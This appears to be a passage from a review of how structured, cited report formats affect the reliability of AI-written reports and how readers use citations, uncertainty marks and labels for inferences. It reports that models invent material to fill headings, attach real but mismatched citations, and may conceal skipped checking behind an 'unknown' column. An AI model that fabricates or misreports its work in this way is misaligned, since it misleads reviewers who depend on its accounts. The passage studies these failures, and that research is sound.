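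Reviewers still need to read the entries when a report uses this format. A model could write "A nursery (3)" under "Observed" when entry 3 is real but records a cot, not a nursery. Most of the accurate references in the KPMG report had this fault. In the TikTok test, NotebookLM attached citations and made fewer errors than its rivals, but it still made some. Citations also can't confirm the last column. To verify that the occupants are unknown, the reviewer has to search the whole record, so that column could hide work the model skipped.

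A heading can lead the model to invent something to put under it, so the instructions should allow the model to leave a section empty. That may not be enough, because in the test with software bug reports, the model still invented material when it could have written "Not specified". A general request for accuracy even made most models' conclusions broader. Permission to leave a section empty should work better with a model whose training gave credit for admitting ignorance, but none of the training studies here tested that combination on reports with headings.

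### Whether readers use the marks

Readers benefit from citations and labels only if they act on them. In an experiment by Warren, Sun and colleagues, reprinted in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people judged claims and an AI's verdicts on them, and could easily open the evidence. They consistently relied on that evidence, whatever kind of explanation the AI gave and however certain it was. They also tried to guess how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had hidden the sources' names.

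People in experiments may be more diligent than people at work. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who didn't appear to open the supporting material, so their results show what people do with evidence once they look at it, but don't measure how often they look.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display closer to the house format. The display split an AI's answers and the scientific papers behind them into claims, then marked which claims in the answer were unsupported and which claims in the papers the answer had omitted. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text both with this display and with ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less with the display, but they didn't change its text significantly more. They liked the breakdown but found the screen cluttered, and they had limited time.

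The study measured reliance by how much of the text people changed, so it could have missed small but important corrections. Even so, Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people kept relying on the AI's text to avoid a demanding task. A warning can lower people's trust in the text without making it easier to correct.

Marking uncertain phrases can also mislead readers about the rest of a report. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for finding phrases a model is unsure about, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. This matters most for errors the model repeats with confidence, which the method is least likely to mark. The house format has the same weakness, because a guess that the model files under "Observed" looks more reliable than it would in ordinary prose.

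### When the reader wants the inference

One objection to the strict format is that it leaves out what the reader wants to know. A housing officer wants to know whether a family lives in the house, and may have no use for a list of furniture. *Beyond Literal Summarization* makes the same objection for medicine. It counts diagnoses and guideline-based care plans as legitimate inferences in a clinical note, even when the conversation didn't state them.

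A report can still include an inference if it is marked as one. For example, the ulcer diagnosis could have been included as "likely". A doctor who reads that a treatment is "inferred from guidelines" can consider it without assuming that a colleague has already prescribed it.

A clinical note marked "inferred" on every second line would be tiring to read, and doctors might stop noticing the word. It might be enough to mark only the inferences that could change a decision, though someone would then have to choose them. "May" is also imprecise, since it covers both a 90% chance that someone lives in the house and a 60% chance that the back room is a nursery. A reader who has to act on the report therefore needs the reason for each guess as well as the label.
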